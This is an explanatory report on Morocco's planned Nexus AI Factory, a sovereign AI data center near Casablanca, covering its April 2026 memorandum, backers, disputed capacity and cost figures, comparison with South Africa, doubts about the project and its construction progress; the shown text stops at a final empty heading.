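# The Nexus AI Factory, Morocco's planned $1.2 billion sovereign AI data center

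## The April 2026 agreement and the companies behind it

The Nexus AI Factory is a planned artificial intelligence (AI) complex in Morocco, with a data center, a training center and an innovation hub. Its developer is Nexus Core Systems, a young company with an office in London. The first site is at Nouaceur, on the outskirts of Casablanca, and Nexus intends to add a second in the north of the country. Press coverage usually describes the complex as a $1.2 billion, 500-megawatt project. In October 2026 the data center near Casablanca was still in early design, as Daoudi reported in *FiveNines Group Leads Development of 20MW AI Data Center Near Casablanca* (2026).

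The project's founding document is a memorandum of understanding signed at GITEX Africa, a technology trade fair held in Marrakech from 7 to 9 April 2026. According to Ecofin Agency's *Morocco Signs $1.28 Billion MoU to Build AI Factory* (2026), Nexus signed it on 8 April with three Moroccan public bodies: the ministry responsible for digital transition, the ministry responsible for investment, and AMDIE, the state agency that promotes investment and exports.

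*Nexus Factory Launch at GITEX Africa Positions Morocco as a Future AI Gateway* (Bouzaroita, 2026), a Morocco World News article, lists the same four parties and names two dignitaries who attended. They were Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, the minister delegate for digital transition, whose ministry was a party to the agreement, and Duke Buchan III, the US ambassador. The US government was not a party. Buchan wrote on X the next day that he had "witnessed something historic".

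Nvidia, Naver and Lloyds Capital, the three companies that most headlines link to the project, do not appear among the signatories in any of the April accounts. Developing Telecoms' *Nexus to build US$1.2 billion AI factory in Morocco* (2026), which follows Nexus's announcement, lists the same four signatories and adds only that Nvidia and Lloyds Capital "will be involved". Other outlets did not separate the signatories from the companies linked to the project. iAfrica wrote that a consortium of Nexus, Nvidia, Naver and Lloyds Capital would build the factory. By August, allAfrica's *Le Maroc, futur leader continental africain des data centers et de l'IA* (2026) described Naver's cloud business and Nvidia as leading the consortium and placed Nexus third, as the operator. Nexus and the three companies formed a consortium in 2025, according to Developing Telecoms, but the April memorandum is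 between Nexus and the Moroccan state.

Repetition across articles is poor evidence for a detail here, because much of the coverage reworks statements from the ministry or the company. The trade fair's website, GITEX Africa (2026), carries Bouzaroita's article word for word.

### What the parties agreed

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of intent that usually doesn't oblige anyone to build or pay anything. If the project goes ahead, the parties then sign binding contracts for land, power, equipment and loans. Bouzaroita describes the signing as the "operational launch" of the first phases, which overstates how far a memorandum can advance the project.

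"AI factory" is Nvidia's name for a data center used mainly to train and run AI models. In *Everywhere, All at Once*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Harris wrote of computing infrastructure "to manufacture intelligence in AI factories". The term compares the data center to a plant that takes in electricity and data and produces trained models and answers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the work. These chips were first made for drawing images, and they can carry out many simple calculations at once, which is what AI models need. Nvidia counts cloud providers, telecoms companies and "sovereign AI builders" among the customers now building AI factories with its products. Sovereign AI means AI computing that a country can keep under its own law and control, though people disagree about how much control the word requires.

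The industry states the size of a data center in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, because the power supply limits how many chips can run at once. The figure can refer either to the IT load, which is the power available to the computers, or to the power drawn by the whole site, which is higher because cooling uses electricity and some is lost on the way to the machines. A data center with 16 MW of IT load therefore needs a grid connection of more than 16 MW.

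Under the agreement, Nexus is to invest 12 billion Moroccan dirhams in two phases. The first phase costs 5 billion dirhams and provides 16 MW at Nouaceur. The second costs 7 billion and adds 20 MW at a separate site in northern Morocco, whose exact location was not specified in the April announcements. Ecofin Agency took these figures from the digital ministry's statement. Developing Telecoms got the same figures from the company and specifies that the 16 MW and 20 MW are IT load, while most other reports call them only "capacity".

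Officially, the training center, which the parties call a Center of Excellence, will offer "high-value services" and develop skills. Jaap Zuiderveld, the chief executive of Nexus, said it would also support the company's global operations from Morocco, so at least part of it would serve Nexus itself. The innovation hub is meant to help new AI products and firms get started. Neither the center nor the hub has its own budget in the reported terms, where both sums of money are tied to megawatts of capacity. The announced forecast is 125 direct jobs, including 50 from the first phase.

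All versions of the timetable include 2027, but they disagree on what will happen that year. According to Bouzaroita, both phases will be in place, at 36 MW, by the end of the year. TechAfrica News' *Morocco Launches "Nexus AI Factory" to Position Itself as Africa's Leading AI Hub* (2026) describes the investment as "beginning in 2027", which would allow completion much later. Developing Telecoms reports that Nexus will construct both phases within 2027. The end of 2027 is probably the best date to hold Nexus to, since it is the only one given with a megawatt figure, but a memorandum does not make it binding.

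### $1.2 billion or $1.28 billion, 36 megawatts or 500

The parties stated the investment as 12 billion dirhams, and each outlet did its own conversion, so the published dollar figures differ. Ecofin Agency reported $1.28 billion, which implies a rate of about 9.4 dirhams to the dollar. Developing Telecoms gave $1.29 billion in its text but $1.2 billion in its headline. 7news, a Moroccan news site, wrote "around $1.2bn", which matches a round ten dirhams to the dollar.

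Middle East AI News' *Nexus Core Systems signs Morocco AI factory MoU* (2026) converts dirhams to dollars at inconsistent rates. The 12 billion dirhams for Nexus become $1.28 billion, while the 100 billion dirhams that Morocco hopes to gain from its national AI strategy become $10 billion. The article also converts the project's two phases to $550 million and $750 million, which add up to $1.3 billion. These differences don't reflect any change in the project, so the dirham figure is the reliable one.

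The April agreement covers only the first two phases, which total 36 MW. The 500 MW figure is the full buildout, the largest size the project might one day reach, and according to Developing Telecoms it dates back to the plan the consortium announced in 2025. The 12 billion dirhams therefore pay for about 7% of the full capacity. The April terms set no price or date for the other 464 MW.

Some coverage can give the impression that the $1.2 billion pays for all 500 MW. Buchan's post on X set "$1.2 billion in initial investment" beside "500 megawatts of planned capacity". Both figures are accurate, but readers have to infer from the word "initial" that the investment doesn't cover the full capacity. Bouzaroita's article opens with a $1.2 billion data center with a target of 500 MW and mentions only further down that the money pays for 36 MW. The summary in Middle East AI News is more precise,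 giving 36 MW by the end of 2027, after which the project "could keep building capacity up to 500 MW".

The same outlet expected Africa's data centers to reach a combined 400 MW by the end of 2026, with Morocco holding roughly 35% of that. allAfrica similarly reported that 500 MW exceeds the combined capacity of the continent's five largest data center markets. The first two phases would add 9% to the expected 400 MW, which is a large increase for two sites but far less than a doubling of the continent's capacity.

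Reports differ on the size of the full buildout. In October 2026 Daoudi, citing a British construction magazine, put the planned total at 180 MW. Five days later The North Africa Post's *UK Group Joins $1.2 Bln Nexus AI Factory in Morocco* (2026) still gave 500 MW. Neither article mentions the other number, so it is unclear whether Nexus has scaled back the project or the two figures measure different things.

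Morocco's government has also announced a second 500 MW data center, which can be confused with Nexus. It is planned for Dakhla, on the Atlantic coast of Western Sahara, and would also run on renewable power. It is part of the national AI strategy and separate from the Nexus project.

### Nexus Core Systems and Lloyds Capital

iAfrica described Nexus as a U.S. specialist in AI infrastructure, while 7news called it a "British tech firm" and Ecofin Agency and Middle East AI News called it a London-based company. The British company register supports the last two descriptions. CorpSignals' *Nexus Core Systems Ops Ltd*, a page of register data, lists a private limited company of that name, incorporated on 13 March 2025, with its registered office in a suite at 75 Grosvenor Street in London. Its recorded business is professional services and management consulting. None of the other sources explains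 the American label, which may have come from the prominence of Nvidia and the US ambassador at the launch.

The label matters more for Nexus than for most companies because Nexus sells itself partly on not being American. According to *Nexus Core Systems*, an entry in Baxtel's data center directory, the company aims to operate without exposure to US jurisdiction, including the Patriot Act and the Cloud Act, which American authorities can use to demand data. A US company would have difficulty offering customers the same separation from US law.

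The British filings give the investor's name as Lloyds Capital Fzco. iAfrica wrote "Lloyd Capital", while nearly all other coverage used "Lloyds Capital". "Fzco" stands for "free zone company", a legal form used in the United Arab Emirates, which is consistent with Middle East AI News describing the investor as a Dubai-based investment firm. None of the coverage connects the firm with Lloyds Banking Group or the Lloyd's of London insurance market, despite the similar names.

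Ecofin Agency writes that Nexus was founded in 2025 "in partnership with Lloyds Capital", and the filings show how close that partnership was at the start. Until 7 October 2025 Lloyds Capital Fzco was a "person with significant control" of the London company, which in British law generally means holding more than a quarter of the shares or votes, or some equivalent power. On that day it gave up the position and another company, Nexus Core Systems Ltd, took it over. This looks like an ordinary reorganisation that put a parent company on top of the operating one. The two filings do not settle who owns the parent, so Lloyds Capital may still control the group from one level up, or may have reduced its stake. (CorpSignals' own summary of the London company lists no owners at all, which is hard to square with the filings on the same page. The filings are the better evidence.)

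Zuiderveld, the chief executive, and Christopher Yoshida, the chairman, represented Nexus in Marrakech. Zuiderveld is Dutch, studied economics in Rotterdam and has had a long career in technology sales. A speaker's biography on Deloitte's website dates from his time as Nvidia's vice president for its consumer, enterprise, automotive and embedded businesses in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Before that he led the global direct sales force at Colt, a network company in London, and held senior posts at ACN and Active 24. He knows Nexus's most important supplier from the inside and has sold to corporate customers across the region Nexus wants to serve. For building large data centers, which takes different skills, Nexus has a head of infrastructure, Bastian Remmlinger, and has hired outside firms.

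The coverage names no data center that Nexus has already built. Baxtel's entry says the company "designs, builds, and operates" data center platforms, while Ecofin Agency writes that Nexus plans to develop several AI factories around the world. Middle East AI News calls the Moroccan one its flagship. The London company was less than thirteen months old when Nexus signed the memorandum. A company that young can still deliver a project like this if it has experienced contractors and committed funding, but it has no record of its own for outsiders to check.

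Nexus seems to have bought 20 hectares of land at Nouaceur from Princess Lalla Meryem, the elder sister of King Mohammed VI. Middle East AI News reported the purchase as recent, citing the newsletter Africa Intelligence. The claim rests on that newsletter alone, and Middle East AI News says it wrote and edited its page with AI assistance. If the report is right, the purchase is a firmer commitment than anything in the memorandum.

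### Nvidia, Naver and TAQA Morocco

The $1.2 billion is the initial budget of the Nexus AI Factory, not an investment by Nvidia, whose role is to supply the technology, according to *Nvidia confirme deux grands projets d'intelligence artificielle au Maroc* (Betty de G., 2026), an article on the news site Bladi.net. In such a project, Nexus would normally pay Nvidia for chips.

Nvidia has publicly endorsed the plan. On 21 September 2026 it published an article on its African business that described the Nexus AI Factory as a $1.2 billion, 500 MW project using its Blackwell processors. Less than three weeks later, Daoudi reported that the data center near Casablanca would follow a reference design for Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's next generation of equipment after Blackwell. Such a change is normal while a data center is still being designed, because the chips are installed last. It suggests that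 Nexus had not finalized its hardware order when Nvidia's article came out, though Nvidia may have repeated an older description.

The same Nvidia article covers a second project in Morocco that is easy to confuse with Nexus. Cassava Technologies, Nvidia's first cloud partner in Africa, plans to install Nvidia computing in Morocco, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria, after South Africa, in a program that could cost up to $720 million across the continent. Nvidia has given no location, size or date for Cassava's Moroccan site. Cassava's program also weakens the official claim at the Nexus launch, repeated by 7news, that Morocco would have Africa's first AI factory, because Betty de G. uses the same term for Cassava's network, in which South Africa came first. Buchan's wording, the first sovereign AI platform "of its kind" in Africa, is narrower and harder to disprove.

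Naver's position is the least settled of the three. Naver is a South Korean internet company that runs its own cloud service and develops its own AI models. According to Middle East AI News, it will work with Nexus to operate the data center platform and deliver AI services on it, which would make it the partner closest to the customers. Ecofin Agency names Naver Cloud and Nvidia as sources of Nexus's technology. But Developing Telecoms and TechAfrica News listed only Nvidia and Lloyds Capital as partners in the April announcement, and Developing Telecoms mentions Naver only as a member of the 2025 consortium. So allAfrica's description of a consortium led by Naver Cloud fits the 2025 plan better than the April 2026 terms, though Naver may well still intend to run the platform.

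TAQA Morocco, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi energy company TAQA, is to supply the electricity. Nexus says a "strategic partnership" with the company will let both phases run entirely on renewable power. TAQA Morocco did not sign the April memorandum either, so any commitment to deliver that power has to come from a separate contract with Nexus.

On the Moroccan side, the digital ministry has the most direct interest, since the project serves its Digital 2030 strategy, a 2024 program that aims to raise the digital economy to 5% of national output. The investment ministry and AMDIE took part as promoters of foreign investment, and Bouzaroita reports that both restated their commitment to attracting it. The reported terms name Nexus as the investor in both phases and mention no public money, so the Moroccan state's only known contribution so far is its backing.

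## Why the backers chose Morocco, and what doubters answer

Officials who support the Nexus AI Factory mostly describe Morocco as a safe place to invest. The companies put more weight on geography. They want to sell computing to Europe from a nearby country that they say is cheaper to operate in.

### The backers' case

In an April statement that Ecofin Agency published, Nexus chief executive Jaap Zuiderveld credited Morocco with "a combination of political stability, forward-looking leadership and strong talent". Stability matters a lot for a data center because the owner can't move the building or the grid connection if conditions worsen. The chips also lose value every year, even when they sit idle. A company that expects power cuts, sudden tax changes or a fight over permits will demand a higher return or build somewhere else.

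Duke Buchan III, the US ambassador, made a similar argument at the opening of the trade fair. According to Kasraoui (2026), in *GITEX Africa 2026*, he said reforms, stability and certainty attract investors to Morocco, and called it the only African country where investment is growing steadily. Kasraoui gives no figures for this sweeping claim. Buchan also had American exports in mind. On the eve of the fair he wrote that dozens of US companies would attend to show American leadership in technology, and after the signing he stressed that Nvidia would power the project. His post, quoted in Connecting Africa's *Gitex Africa 2026* (2026), calls Morocco "the AI gateway for Africa, Europe, and beyond".

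Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, the digital minister, said the project would develop Morocco's digital infrastructure and strengthen its capabilities in digital technology. The analyst Thierry Berthier made this argument more fully on allAfrica in August. He wrote that a growing share of African data sits on servers outside the continent, so other economies earn part of its value. Processing more of that data in Morocco would bring the country skilled jobs, tax revenue and technical knowledge.

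The authorities have also made land available. On 2 March 2026, the Casablanca-Settat regional council set aside 666 hectares at Nouaceur for large industrial projects, including the data center, according to Yabiladi's *AI data center project in Morocco clears land acquisition hurdle*. Okeke (2026) explains in *Morocco's $1.2bn AI Data Centre Clears Land Phase* that industrial land around Casablanca was scarce and that the recent demolition of illegal warehouses had made the shortage worse.

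Naver made the commercial argument for Morocco on 13 June 2025, when it announced that it was joining the project. It said that Morocco lies 15 km from mainland Europe, has several direct undersea cables, and offers competitively priced electricity and operations. According to Naver, the consortium would use these advantages to supply Europe with "more cost-effective and reliable AI infrastructure". Naver also made a political argument, saying that Europe's two main problems in AI were data sovereignty and technological independence and that it could help with both. Chae Seon-ju, who heads Naver's strategic business division, said that the company's earlier projects in Saudi Arabia had led to its place in the consortium. She called the Moroccan project a turning point in its expansion into the European market.

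Nexus made nearly the same pitch in 2025. According to Intelligent CXO's *Nexus Core Systems to build 500 MW AI factory in Morocco*, it planned to deliver "sovereign compute capacity to the European market", with governments and businesses as customers. It also planned to support Morocco's leading industries. The article names Maroc Telecom, the country's largest telecoms company, as a backer, although Naver did not list it as a consortium member.

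The 15 km figure is the width of the Strait of Gibraltar and understates the site's distance from its customers. Nouaceur is about 300 km south of the strait, and most European customers are much farther north. These customers care about latency, the delay before data arrives. Light travels through glass fiber at roughly 200 km per millisecond, so every 100 km of cable adds about one millisecond to a round trip. Berthier puts latency from Morocco to southern Europe below 20 milliseconds, which is low enough for chatbots, voice assistants and most business software. Latency to the customer hardly matters for training a model, which can take weeks.

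Having several cables also protects against outages. Anchors and undersea landslides sometimes cut cables, and an operator with only one would lose its connection to foreign customers until a ship repaired it. Berthier counts about ten cables landing in Morocco.

If all of this is true, a European company could rent AI computing that costs less than at home, adds only a few milliseconds of network delay and does not come from an American cloud provider. That would be a good offer whether or not Morocco was the first with such a project.

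### The claim that Morocco beat South Africa

The earliest known claim that Morocco was chosen over other African countries is in The North Africa Post's *Morocco Attracts $1.2 billion Initial Investment for AI Factory*, which was online by 10 April 2026, two days after the signing. The article says that "South Africa and other African countries were competing for this major project", but that the investors selected Morocco for its stability, location and infrastructure. It names no source for this and mentions no tender, shortlist or South African bid.

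Other writers then made the claim more definite without adding evidence. *How Morocco Just Signed Africa's Boldest Bet on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Africa.com feature, added Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt to the list of countries that the investors had "reportedly considered". By 18 April, AI in Arabia's *Morocco's $1.28 Billion AI Factory* (2026) had reported that Morocco outbid South Africa, the supposed frontrunner, citing unnamed "sources familiar with the competitive process". AlgeriaTech later wrote that the project "is not a plan on paper", relying on another news site's report of the deal.

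The explanation in AI in Arabia also conflicts with the dates, because it attributes Morocco's win partly to quick land approvals and partly to its hosting of GITEX Africa in the spring of 2026. The consortium had settled on Morocco by June 2025, when executives from Naver, TAQA Morocco and Lloyds met at an Nvidia conference in Paris to discuss building the data center in Morocco. The regional council set aside the land nearly nine months later.

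Zuiderveld, Buchan and Seghrouchni, the people best placed to know about a contest, named no rival country in their published statements, and neither did Naver in 2025. In the days before the signing, both Yabiladi and Daoudi (2026), in *Data Center*, attributed the choice to Morocco's closeness to Europe and its cables, and neither mentioned a rival.

None of the accounts documents a tender, a shortlist or a bid. South Africa may well have been considered, since companies often compare several countries in private before they pick a site. But the claim is at best the investors' own version of their decision, and no named investor has made it.

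### How the two countries compare

The comparison is useful even if there was no contest, because South Africa is the obvious alternative for a large data center in Africa. Berthier takes his counts of data centers from a report by the firm Heirs Technologies. The count of certified facilities comes from *Wow! Morocco Leads Africa in Certified Data Center Construction* (Vota, 2026). The distances are straight lines, and the signal times are the physical minimum over those distances, so actual signal times are longer.

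| | Morocco | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers in operation, end of 2025 (Berthier) | 8, all in Casablanca | 49 |
| Facilities certified as built, August 2026 (Vota) | 17 | 5 at most |
| Distance to Madrid | 840 km from Casablanca | 8,100 km from Johannesburg |
| Minimum round trip for a signal to Madrid | 8 milliseconds | 81 milliseconds |

South Africa has a larger data center industry than Morocco. Together with Nigeria, it holds roughly 80% of Africa's operating capacity, according to a market study that Vota cites. Middle East AI News gave Morocco a 35% share, but both figures can't be right because they add up to more than 100%. The 80% figure fits the counts of data centers better, so the 35% is probably too high or includes unbuilt capacity.

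Morocco leads Africa in certified data centers, with 17 of the continent's 50 by Vota's count. The certificates come from the Uptime Institute, a company that grades data centers by how well they keep running when equipment fails or needs repair. In a Tier III facility, staff can service any part without switching off the computers, and a Tier IV facility also survives any single failure. Vota counted only finished buildings that Uptime's engineers had tested, not certified designs. Two of the Moroccan facilities, which belong to N+ONE and Orange Maroc, are in Nouaceur, so Moroccan operators can already meet an international standard close to the Nexus site.

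Most of the certified centers differ from the business Nexus plans, though. Many serve a single bank, ministry or telecoms company, which probably explains why Berthier's source found only eight data centers in Morocco when 17 facilities are certified. Racks of AI chips draw several times the power of ordinary racks and need different cooling. South Africa has fewer certified sites, but one in Centurion is among the few in Africa to reach Tier IV.

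None of the backers has published figures for comparing electricity between countries. Naver mentioned competitive costs when addressing European customers, but gave no tariff. South Africa had years of rolling blackouts, which peaked in 2023 and eased sharply in 2024. That record would worry any data center developer, but it doesn't prove that Morocco's grid would serve a large AI site better.

The price of power may also matter less than the backers suggest. If the first phase ran at 16 MW continuously, it would use about 140 million kilowatt-hours a year, excluding cooling. Saving five US cents per kilowatt-hour would come to $7 million a year, or little more than 1% of the phase's planned cost of 5 billion dirhams. That would help, but it would not make up for a long delay or for chips without customers.

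A developer with Europe in mind had good reasons to choose Morocco over South Africa, because Morocco is much closer. The number of cables probably doesn't separate the two countries, since South Africa also has several international ones. But a signal from Johannesburg would take about ten times as long to reach a Spanish company as one from Casablanca. The extra delay is tolerable for a chatbot but would be noticeable in a live voice service. A developer that wanted to sell mainly to African businesses would more naturally have started in South Africa, which has more of them nearby. Techpoint Africa's *Cassava Technologies and Nvidia's AI infrastructure rollout is a $720m endeavour* describes the country as a common starting point for technology projects on the continent because of its relatively mature market and good connections.

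### Cassava's AI factory and the word "first"

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean telecoms entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa, chose to start in South Africa. In March 2025, it announced that it would build Africa's first AI factory with Nvidia. TechCentral reported that the equipment would go into Cassava's South African data centers by June 2025 and later into its sites in four more countries, including Morocco. Naver announced the Moroccan consortium almost three months after Cassava's announcement.

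Techpoint Africa reports that Cassava planned to install 12,000 GPUs in the five countries over three to four years, at a cost of up to $720 million, a figure it took from Bloomberg. The same article estimates that each GPU costs $45,000 to $60,000. At $60,000 each, 12,000 GPUs would cost $720 million, so the total seems to cover only the chips and not buildings, cooling or power.

It is unclear when the South African factory opened. allAfrica's *Nvidia Targets Morocco As Next Hub in Africa Ai Push* (2025) gives June 2025 as the launch date. But that November, The Rockefeller Foundation's *Cassava Technologies and Rockefeller Foundation Expand Access to Artificial Intelligence Computing* (2025) still referred to Cassava's "plans to build" it. Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* (March 2026) says the company "is deploying" the factory,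 though in the same release a manager at South Africa's national research council welcomed its launch. June 2025 was probably a target, and the factory seems to have come into use in stages.

By autumn 2026 the factory's existence was no longer in doubt. In September, *Nvidia zet zwaar in op Marokko met twee AI-projecten* (Badel, 2026) reported that Cassava already had an AI factory in South Africa. The same month, Cassava and Vodafone launched one in Egypt that rents Nvidia computing to government bodies and businesses (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*). In November, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (Bannier, 2026) reported that the company's AI factories were filling faster than expected.

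It is harder to establish how many GPUs Cassava has running. In August 2026 a separate group of companies began installing just over 400 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa for what they called the most powerful AI cloud in Africa, according to tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud*. *Nvidia's top AI chips are coming to a Centurion data centre* (van Rooyen, 2026) identifies the chips as B300s, Nvidia's top model at the time. Newer chips do more work each, but the claim would still be odd if Cassava already had a large part of its planned 12,000 GPUs running in South Africa. Either Cassava had installed few of them there, or the group was exaggerating.

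Nexus can't be Africa's first AI factory, because Cassava announced its own earlier and had it working while Nexus was still at the design stage. Nvidia, which is to supply both companies, in effect supported Cassava's claim in a 2026 blog post, which said that Nvidia's network of AI cloud partners now reached six continents after the addition of Cassava in Africa.

In October 2026 The North Africa Post was still calling the Nexus project the first sovereign AI platform in Africa. Supporters can defend that claim by stressing the word "sovereign", but Cassava Technologies uses it too. In its March release, Cassava wrote that sovereign AI factories "keep intelligence securely within borders", and one of its software suppliers called the service a sovereign AI cloud. Nexus promises its customers much the same thing. Cassava also has a better claim to African ownership, since Nexus is based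 in London. The Moroccan project does have a signed agreement with a government and a much larger planned size. If Nexus builds all 500 MW, it could fairly call the complex Africa's largest AI factory.

### Five doubts about the project

Few people have criticized the Nexus AI Factory in print. Most of the doubts below come from writers who welcome the project or who are discussing similar ones, and they often raise them in only a sentence or two. This section develops those doubts more fully.

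Okeke doubts whether the project will arrive on time. Five days before the signing, he wrote that the main open questions were the speed of construction and whether Morocco's grid and regulators could keep pace. Africa.com and AI in Arabia, both enthusiastic about the deal, also wrote that its success would depend on execution. These concerns are reasonable because Nexus has not yet finished a data center and has already missed its first opening dates. It needs a design, permits, a grid connection, cooling and thousands of chips, and a delay in any one of these can hold up the rest. The memorandum doesn't bind Nexus to its timetable.

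No critic seems to have publicly questioned whether Nexus can raise the money, but financing has been a problem elsewhere in Africa. DG Trésor, the economic arm of the French finance ministry, writes that the largest cloud companies held back from investing on the continent until 2018 because their investment committees wanted a clear business case first. Cassava, which has working sites and paying customers, is still looking for outside money. *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in November that the company was in talks with American and Middle Eastern investors. Nexus would have to persuade similar investors without a site in operation. A data center's owner pays for most of the chips before earning anything from them, so lenders usually want customers under contract, and Nexus has announced none.

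Doubts about electricity have so far concerned the amount more than the source. Okeke asked whether the grid could support a 500 MW site, and Africa.com listed energy delivery among the factors that could decide the outcome. Neither disputed the promise to run entirely on renewable power, and nobody else appears to have disputed it publicly. Writing about the 400-GPU cluster in South Africa, tech.africa called power "the real constraint" and asked whether the machines could run continuously on the national grid. A skeptic could ask the same about Nexus. Customers expect an AI data center to work day and night, but solar panels produce nothing after dark and wind power varies. Unless the project has storage or a backup, it will sometimes need power from Morocco's grid, much of which comes from coal. "Entirely renewable" might then mean only that TAQA Morocco generates as much clean electricity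 in a year as the site uses.

Berthier, who admires Morocco's strategy, names sovereignty as its main challenge, along with finding a place between the American and Chinese technology giants. Morocco provides the territory and the law, but the project relies on foreign partners. The chips are American, the developer is based in London, the investor is from Dubai, the power supplier belongs to an Abu Dhabi group, and Naver, which may run the platform, is Korean. A Moroccan ministry could keep its data in Nouaceur and still depend on foreign companies for the hardware, the software updates and the decision to keep operating. Buchan praised the project for being powered by American technology, but that would worry someone who wants Morocco to control its own computing.

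The last doubt is how much Moroccans and other Africans would benefit. Africa.com conceded that some readers would find 125 direct jobs modest for an investment of this size, but replied that the figure leaves out the work such a site creates in surrounding businesses. The investment works out at 96 million dirhams, or about $10 million, per direct job. Africa.com also asked how open the platform would be to users elsewhere in Africa. Berthier questioned how quickly the market could absorb so much new capacity, given that African data centers run at about 40% of capacity on average, compared with 70 to 80% in Europe and the Middle East. tech.africa asked how much of the South African cluster would go to African customers and how much to buyers abroad. That question matters even more for Nexus, which plans to sell to Europe. If the plan succeeds, European companies would get cheaper computing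 and the investors would get the profits, while Morocco would give up land and clean electricity that other industries could have used.

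## How far the project has got since 2025

When Naver announced the Moroccan consortium on 13 June 2025, it promised a 40 MW first phase before the end of that year. Sixteen months later, Nexus had chosen a site and hired a design team, but construction had not begun. The companies had also postponed the opening twice, cut the first phase by more than half and started planning for a newer generation of chips.

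### From 40 MW in 2025 to 36 MW in 2027

Naver announced in June 2025 that the first phase would launch in the fourth quarter with Nvidia's Blackwell GB200 processors, and that the site would then grow in stages to 500 MW. "Launch" could mean the start of work or of service, but Naver also promised that the 40 MW would be "built within this year". AGBI's *Work on Morocco’s 500MW data centre to start this year* (2025) also put the start of the first phase in the fourth quarter, which would have left at most three months to build all 40 MW.

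Within a week, Nexus's own press release scheduled the launch for a later date, the first quarter of 2026, with "over 40 MW". Startup Recipe's *Global Consortium Led by Nexus Core Systems to Build AI Factory* (2025) dates the release to 19 June, while a copy on BeBeez dates it to 18 June. Nexus planned to use modular construction, in which a factory makes large sections of the data center and workers connect them on site. It expected this to speed up the work and keep on-site risks low.

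The release does not mention Nvidia, although Naver had listed it as a consortium member days earlier. Nexus referred to "next-generation AI accelerators" without naming a manufacturer. Nexus also changed its leadership between the two versions of its plan. Christopher Yoshida was chief executive at the time of the release, but by April 2026 he was chairman and Jaap Zuiderveld ran the company.

The data center did not open in the first quarter of 2026. On 3 April, MEA Tech Watch's *Morocco’s 500MW AI data centre project clears land phase* (2026) reported that the 40 MW first phase was several months late. Five days later, the memorandum replaced it with two phases of 16 MW and 20 MW, 36 MW in total. Both are due in 2027, two years after Naver's date.

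A 16 MW site needs fewer chips, a smaller grid connection and less money before the first customers pay. Nexus may have chosen the smaller size for those reasons, or because it could not finance 40 MW at once. The reported April statements don't include a reason.

Several outlets mixed the old plan with the new one. iAfrica covered the April announcement but described the old plan's 40 MW first phase. Techsoma dates the project to mid-2024 but probably meant mid-2025, since Nexus's London company did not exist until March 2025.

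| Date | Source | First phase | Full buildout | Chips | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | NAVER | 40 MW | 500 MW | Blackwell GB200 | Built within 2025 |
| 18 or 19 June 2025 | Nexus, in Startup Recipe | Over 40 MW | "Up to 500 MW of renewable energy" | No maker named | First quarter of 2026 |
| 8 April 2026 | Memorandum, in Middle East AI News | 16 MW, then 20 MW | Up to 500 MW | Nvidia, no model given | 36 MW by end of 2027 |
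| 21 September 2026 | Nvidia, in *Nvidia confirme deux grands projets d'intelligence artificielle au Maroc* | Not given | 500 MW | Blackwell | Not given |
| 8 October 2026 | Daoudi | 20 MW near Casablanca | 180 MW | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Not given |
| 13 October 2026 | The North Africa Post | 16 MW, then 20 MW | 500 MW | Not given | Two phases through 2027 |

### Nvidia's statement of September 2026

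News sites reported Nvidia's article of 21 September 2026 as confirmation of the Moroccan project. *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) put the 500 MW figure in the headline and described the factory as "now sited near Casablanca". The fullest account, *Nvidia confirme deux grands projets d'intelligence artificielle au Maroc*, reported that Nvidia still listed a capacity of 500 MW and Blackwell processors.

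Both details had been public since April. The account includes no opening date and no mention of a chip order or work on the site, so Nvidia seems to have confirmed that it supports the plan without adding anything about the project's progress.

The endorsement still has some value to Nexus, whose 2025 press release did not mention Nvidia. Nvidia's leading processors have often been scarce, and a developer with the manufacturer's public support probably has a better chance of getting them than an unknown company. But Nvidia would earn money from selling chips to Nexus, and it loses almost nothing by praising the plan even if the data center is never built.

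### The appointment of FiveNines

In October Nexus put FiveNines Group, a UK-based construction and engineering company, in charge of developing a 20 MW data center on the outskirts of Casablanca. According to Daoudi, FiveNines's first tasks are to define the project's requirements, study its feasibility and develop the concept design.

A feasibility study tests whether the site, power supply and budget can support the building the owner wants. The concept design then sets the basic layout and the approach to power and cooling, before engineers work out the details. FiveNines is to combine the results into a package for discussions with the Moroccan authorities and later permit applications. It will also set technical standards, coordinate the other consultants, and plan construction and purchasing.

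Three more firms are on the team. Zutari, an engineering consultancy with roots in South Africa, is the lead designer. R&B MEP is responsible for the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, and Fonto Energy for delivering the substation. Bastian Remmlinger, Nexus's head of infrastructure, told The North Africa Post that he was pleased with FiveNines' services "so far", which suggests the firm was at work before the announcement.

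This is the best evidence of progress since the spring, because Nexus now has specialists working on the building. Nexus and the ministries announced a capacity, a budget and a completion year in April, early in the project, and FiveNines was still working on feasibility six months later. Nexus may have done a rougher study beforehand, but the April figures could easily change again once the engineers finish.

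FiveNines has a short but relevant record. In July, Tarre (2026) reported in *FiveNines completes 9.6MW European data centre project* that the company had finished a data center about half the size of the Casablanca one on schedule, as the general contractor responsible for the whole build. Gerry Curran, a former board director at the builder Skanska UK, led the management buyout that created the group. Its board includes Michael Tobin, who used to run the data center company Telecity. In Morocco, FiveNines' announced role is only to manage the design and prepare for construction. Neither October report names a general contractor.

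The size of the site is also unclear. The April agreement put 16 MW at Nouaceur and 20 MW in the north, but FiveNines is working on a 20 MW site near Casablanca. Nexus may have enlarged the first phase or swapped the two sites' capacities. A simpler explanation would be that 16 MW is the IT load, as Developing Telecoms described it, and that cooling and electrical losses bring the total to 20 MW. An overhead of a quarter is realistic for a modern data center, but no report confirms this explanation. The North Africa Post gives both the 20 MW site and the 16 MW first phase in the same article without reconciling them.

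### Vera Rubin chips and a total of 180 MW

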